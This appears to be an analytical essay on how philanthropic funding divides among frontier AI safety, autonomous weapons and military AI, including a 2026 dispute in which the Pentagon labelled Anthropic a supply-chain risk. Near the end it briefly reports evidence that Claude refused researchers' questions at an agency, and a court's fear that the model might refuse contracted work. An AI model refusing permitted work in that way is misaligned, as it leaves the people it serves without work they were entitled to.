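Frontier AI safety has the best year-by-year funding data. Coefficient's commitments for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding doubled from 2024 to 2025. Longview Philanthropy's giving also more than doubled, according to a post by one of its staff that Manifund cites. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving rose from $33 million in 2023 to $41 million in 2024, then fell to $35 million in 2025. Coefficient is so large that the total almost certainly still rose a lot.

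Stop Killer Robots spent about $1.35 million in calendar 2024, if its host's costs ran evenly through each financial year, and about $1.37 million in 2025. Its spending equalled 0.8% of Coefficient's commitments in 2024 and 0.4% in 2025. The share for autonomous weapons therefore probably fell between those two years. It would have held steady only if the other organisations working on the issue had much more than doubled their spending, and the accounts contain no sign of that.

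Records of military AI funding show grants in several years but give few amounts. Carnegie Corporation of New York lists grants to CNAS in 2018, 2021, 2023 and 2024 for work on AI and international security, but not their amounts. The 2024 grant also pays for research on quantum technology. It runs for 24 months from June 2024, so it supported work throughout 2025 that a count of 2025 commitments leaves out. Carnegie also funded the Institute for Security and Technology in June 2021 to study how new technologies affect nuclear stability, including changes in command and control. These records show that Carnegie has been interested in the subject for years, but not whether its spending has increased.

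Manifund's *Trace* breaks down grants by cause and, according to *Announcing Trace*, goes back to 2003, so it could chart these shares in minutes. But its coverage outside AI safety is so patchy that a rising line for autonomous weapons might only mean that someone had entered more old grants.

The combined share for the two military areas will probably fall further in 2026. If frontier AI safety receives the $1.54 billion to $1.85 billion that funders' plans suggest, and the military areas stay at the middle estimate of $4.9 million, their share will drop from 0.9% to about 0.3%. The military areas would need $15 million to $18 million to keep the same share.

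## Whether the shares show the field's priorities

Frontier AI safety received about 99% of the money that donors gave to the three areas in 2025. A critic could take this as proof that the field cares a hundred times as much about future AI models as about weapons that armies already use. The arithmetic is roughly right, since the middle estimate gives frontier AI safety $516 million and the other two areas $4.9 million between them. But getting from what people pay for to what they care about takes three assumptions:

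- The estimates are accurate enough.
- The same donors weigh the three areas against each other.
- Donors give more to a problem when they think it matters more.

Autonomous weapons and military AI receive only a few percent of the money even when every doubtful grant is counted toward them, so it is fairly safe to say that most of it went to frontier AI safety. The estimates are too rough to show which of the two smaller areas donors put first.

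### Donors who never face the choice

Many of the donors in this count probably never chose among all three areas. When Carnegie asked for proposals on new technologies and nuclear risk, a project on AI in early warning competed with projects on space and quantum technology, but not with a test for deceptive language models. The private donors in Geneva who pay for much of Stop Killer Robots' work may never have seen an application from a technical group like Redwood Research.

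Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that worries about autonomous weapons, lost jobs and biased algorithms drove the AI ethics movement. A separate community, with its own research institutes, forums and a few very rich donors, grew up around extinction and other extreme risks. By their account, the two groups have quarrelled over attention and funding and have mostly failed to work together. If autonomous weapons started out as an ethics topic, donors concerned with extreme risks may have overlooked them without deciding that they mattered less.

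Donors who fund several of the areas are better evidence of priorities. Founders Pledge's fund for global catastrophic risks gave about $990,000 to AI projects in 2025. Up to $100,000 of that, or at most about 10%, could count as military AI, and perhaps 5% if half of the grant was for other work. Military AI's share of all the money in the three areas is about 0.4%. One small fund can't represent all donors, but this one could choose between the areas and gave military AI a much larger share than it received overall.

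The overall total mostly reflects Coefficient Giving's grants. Without them, the middle estimate for frontier AI safety falls to about $149 million, and the combined share of the two military areas rises from 0.9% to 2.8%, even though the other donors' priorities haven't changed. Campos and Schiff make a similar point about the years to 2023, when Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $330 million to the field and could promote its strategic views through many channels at once.

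The shares are better evidence of priorities in the case of Coefficient itself. It has paid for work on military AI before, so it knows the area exists, and it could easily have outspent every other donor there. Its small spending on the area seems to be a choice, or at least a result of where its staff look for grants to make.

### What equal concern would cost

Suppose a donor thinks two problems are equally serious and pays ten people to work on each. In this invented example, testing frontier models costs $500,000 per person per year because it requires machine-learning researchers and a lot of computing. Treaty advocacy requires campaigners and travel, and costs perhaps $120,000 per person. The donor therefore spends $5 million a year on the first and $1.2 million on the second, and an outsider sees 81% of the money going to frontier AI safety.

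But costs like these can't explain the whole gap. At those prices, the $516 million for frontier AI safety would pay for about 1,030 people, still 25 times as many as the roughly 41 that $4.9 million would pay for.

Donors' habits probably explain some of the rest. Campos and Schiff find philanthropy on extreme AI risks "unusually focused on technical, rather than social issues". They trace this to the movement's roots among researchers rather than activists, and to the early institutes, which treated the danger mainly as the research problem of aligning AI with human values. Climate and animal welfare campaigners presented their problems as social ones from early on, which gave the general public more to do.

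This judgement is about the sector's history and isn't based on a count of grants. Campos and Schiff also say that much of the sector's effort moved to policy after the release of ChatGPT, and Coefficient's 2025 figures put technical safety at a little under half of its money for safety, security and fieldbuilding. Still, a funder who looks first for technical problems will probably find a treaty campaign a poor fit, however dangerous the weapons are. Funders in this sector also want grantmakers with advanced machine-learning skills, who are hard to hire and may have little experience of judging disarmament work.

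### The case for giving to the smaller areas

A small share can also be a reason to give. If an area has very little money, its best projects may still be unfunded, so an extra dollar could do more there than in an area that already has plenty. Donors who reason this way call the area neglected.

One simple model assumes that every doubling of an area's budget does the same amount of good. If M is the area's budget, the good it does is k × ln(M), and an extra dollar adds:

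k / M

Here k is how much good a doubling does, which depends on how serious the problem is and how well money works against it. If k were the same everywhere, an extra dollar would do about 105 times as much good in the two military areas as in frontier AI safety. So a donor should prefer frontier AI safety only if a doubling there does more than about 105 times as much good as one in the military areas. Some people who worry about human extinction might accept a ratio like that, but most would want an argument for it.

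In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) say that autonomous weapons get little attention compared with the risks of superintelligent AI. They consider the weapons a nearer danger that requires fewer assumptions about future technology. They worry most that a government will find it easier to go to war if it can send machines, because it will lose fewer soldiers and face less political backlash. Better software wouldn't fix this and could make it worse, because more capable weapons can replace more soldiers.

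The funding estimates don't measure attention, but they are consistent with the claimed contrast between present and hypothetical dangers. That contrast is less clear in funding, since frontier AI safety also covers the use of existing models for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The model should count everyone's resources, but the estimates here cover only philanthropy. Governments pay diplomats to attend the UN talks on autonomous weapons, nine governments have supported UNIDIR's work on AI, and AI companies pay their own safety teams. Nobody seems to have added all this up, so the true ratio could be well above or below 105. The model is also unreliable for very small budgets, where the first $100,000 might cover rent and an accountant before it pays for any work on weapons.

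### Whether more money could be used well

Funding a neglected problem is still a bad use of money if money can't change it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the time for discussing full bans was passing, because the major military powers had already committed themselves to autonomous weapons. Ruhl also considers a ban less promising than talks and hotlines. If they are right, giving the treaty campaign ten times as much might not change what the United States, Russia or China buys.

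But donors could fund work on measures other than a ban. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest public reports on what the weapons can do and where armies deploy them, watchdogs inside command centres, international standards for levels of autonomy, and rules on how much military research universities should accept. Armies would have to agree to most of these, but universities could set their own rules, so a donor could fund that work without the military's agreement.

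The other limit is the number of organisations that could use the money. An extra $20 million would be almost 15 times what Stop Killer Robots spent in 2025, and would be hard to spend well in a year.

There are also good arguments against this. Stop Killer Robots' yearly support for its members' projects has fallen by almost $200,000 since the year to March 2021, so it could use at least that much without devising new kinds of work. In the neighbouring field of nuclear risk, most of the proposals that funders found promising recently went unfunded, and some of those applicants would probably take on AI projects if offered funding.

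Money can also create organisations. Spending on AI safety was $1.75 million in 2014, not much more than the campaign spends now. Campos and Schiff describe how later grants paid for courses, fellowships, conferences and new institutes, some of them led by people without the usual academic credentials. They also warn that when a subject gets very little early money, funders may never find out whether it was promising.

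The shortage of organisations looks like a good reason not to give these areas $50 million next year, but it doesn't justify withholding another two or three million.

### Aguirre and his critics

People who worry about global catastrophes disagree about how much priority to give autonomous weapons. In November 2020, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued for giving them more. Part of his argument was that governing these weapons is practice for governing more powerful AI, but he also gave two reasons that don't depend on this.

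One concern is that small drones that hunt people could become weapons of mass destruction, because one person could use them to kill a very large number of people without an army. Aguirre suggested that such drones might cost $100 each. If half of them hit someone and delivery doubles the cost, each death costs $400, so 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. He thought the drones needed might fit in a shipping container. He also expected armies and terrorists to be more willing to use these drones than nuclear weapons, because the drones can target particular people and leave buildings standing.

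His other reason is escalation. Machines that fight other machines have to be unpredictable to the enemy, which makes them harder for their own side to predict, and they may react too fast for anyone to intervene. Aguirre cited estimates of 0.5% to 20% for the chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, and assumed that such a war would kill 1 to 7 billion people. Raising that chance by a tenth would then cause between 500,000 and 150 million deaths on average.

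The longest objections in the comments come from kbog, who had already written two posts defending AI weapons, both listed on the forum's *Autonomous weapon* page. On drone swarms, kbog replied that a $100 drone flies only about 100 metres, that most people are indoors or in vehicles at any time, and that defences would improve along with the drones. Aguirre answered that this assumed attacks would improve slowly and defences quickly, and that he was more worried about small states than about terrorists.

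On escalation, kbog pointed out that wars involving states kill about 87,000 people a year. If automation cut that by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. kbog conceded that a 10% rise in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh this, but thought that figure too pessimistic, and suggested that clashes might even be less likely to escalate if the first losses were machines.

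A small rise in the chance of nuclear war would cancel out the 650,000 lives saved. In the comments, kbog uses a 10% chance of nuclear war and 4 billion deaths as middle values, and with those a rise to 10.02% would be enough. With the lowest of Aguirre's figures, the chance would have to rise from 0.5% to about 0.57%. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether autonomous weapons make nuclear war more or less likely, and neither writer had strong evidence about that. By the end of the exchange, kbog agreed that this risk mattered much more than some of the direct effects.

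They also disagreed about whether a weapons treaty would help people learn to govern advanced AI. kbog asked what people had learned from the 1997 landmine treaty that would help, and feared that a ban would remove a chance to practise building autonomous weapons safely. Aguirre thought the convention against biological weapons was a better comparison. He added that hardly anyone wanted to ban every autonomous weapon, so many would remain to practise on.

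The longer of kbog's earlier posts, from 2019, goes further and concludes, with a lot of uncertainty, that these weapons are somewhat more likely to do good than harm and that opposing them isn't worth the effort. It also argues that campaigns to stigmatise the weapons mostly reach Western democracies, weakening them against Russia and China. Aguirre replied in the comments that countries have to see a weapon as wrong before they will agree to give it up.

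Even so, kbog saw one problem as more important and more neglected, namely who would control such weapons in a struggle for power inside a country. A donor convinced by the 2019 post could still fund work on autonomous weapons, but not the campaign. Some people who give little to this area may have considered the arguments and disagreed, while others may have overlooked the area, and we can't distinguish the two groups from the shares alone.

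### The ultimatum to Anthropic

The three areas seem hardest to separate when an army uses a frontier model, as a dispute in early 2026 illustrates.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. This timeline comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a small site's summary of a court opinion. The dates of the news stories listed on the forum's *Autonomous weapon* page match it.

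Those stories also show that Hegseth publicly declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February. He made the formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The courts have disagreed about the designation, which rests on two laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a federal court in California ruled in August that one version was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other version 2–1. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case required a bad motive, while the appeals court read the other law as requiring only a reasonable finding of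 risk.

Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request.

The dispute was partly about autonomous weapons, but much of the appeals court's reasoning was about how a model behaves. Steptoe reports that the government's evidence included a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. In the passages quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and thought it reasonable to fear that the company might make the model refuse work that its contract allowed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is ordinary frontier AI safety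 work, but here it helped persuade two judges that the model was a risk to national security.

In *The Business of Military AI*, a study for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh and Ayoub (2026) write that the Pentagon used Claude to analyse intelligence and identify targets for strikes on Iran in February 2026. They also describe a $100 million Pentagon contest for software that directs swarms of drones. One successful entry would use an OpenAI model to turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for machines, so a study of that system could reasonably count as work on autonomous weapons, military AI or frontier AI safety.

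Grants made in 2025 can still be sorted into the three areas. Carnegie's course for nuclear specialists is plainly about military AI, and most technical work on frontier models isn't meant for any particular military user. But the areas are probably getting harder to separate. Judging by their titles, about nine of the 15 posts from 2026 on the forum's *Autonomous weapon* page concern the dispute over Claude. A tally for 2026 would be better with a separate line for the military use of frontier models.

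The overlap also makes it harder to infer priorities from the shares. A better test for deception in language models is useful whether a bank or an army runs the model, so some of the $516 million may reduce military dangers too. But it can't replace work on autonomous weapons and military AI. If Simmons-Edler and colleagues are right that capable weapons make wars easier to start, making the model inside a weapon perfectly reliable would not reduce that risk.

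### Donors' money beside military budgets

Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems for 2026. That is about 2,700 times the middle estimate of what donors gave for work on autonomous weapons and military AI in 2025, and 26 times the estimate for frontier AI safety.

The $13.4 billion is too high in some ways and too low in others. It includes remotely operated drones and much else besides AI. It leaves out AI in other weapons and surveillance systems, and in maintenance, supply and office work. Some spending by intelligence units is secret.

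Toh and Ayoub also say that spending on AI-related military programmes could pass $75 billion, but that figure covers many years and shouldn't be compared with one year of grants. One of their examples is a headset contract worth up to $22 billion, which went to Anduril, a maker of autonomous systems, after Microsoft failed to produce an effective prototype. Another is a $25 billion missile defence project in which AI is only one part.

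The comparison does give some indication of how hard change will be. In 2020 Aguirre thought the issue fairly tractable because few companies, if any, were making money from the weapons that a treaty might ban. Anduril's revenue from defence contracts grew from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in 2025, according to Toh and Ayoub. Much of that comes from products that no proposed treaty would cover, but a company growing this fast has more reason to oppose limits than it did in 2020.

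The ratio of 2,700 to one doesn't show that donors give too little or that they have divided their money badly. An army needs more money to buy more drones, but a rule about drones costs about the same to negotiate however many the army owns. Large imbalances also occur outside weapons. The Paris Peace Forum gives a ratio of about 400 to one between AI investment and philanthropic safety research, though the two ratios aren't directly comparable because the 2,700 figure uses a single country's budget request.

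Lobbying is a fairer comparison for advocacy funding than procurement is. Toh and Ayoub report that in 2025 Anduril spent $1.7 million on lobbying and the data company Palantir spent $4.4 million. Their combined $6.1 million compares with roughly $4.9 million that donors gave to the two military areas. The comparison is loose because the companies lobby on many subjects in one country, while the donors also pay for research and talks in several. Lockheed Martin and RTX, two much older contractors, spent another $22.3 million between them. All four companies together spent about six times what the donors gave. Donors could make up the difference with less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.
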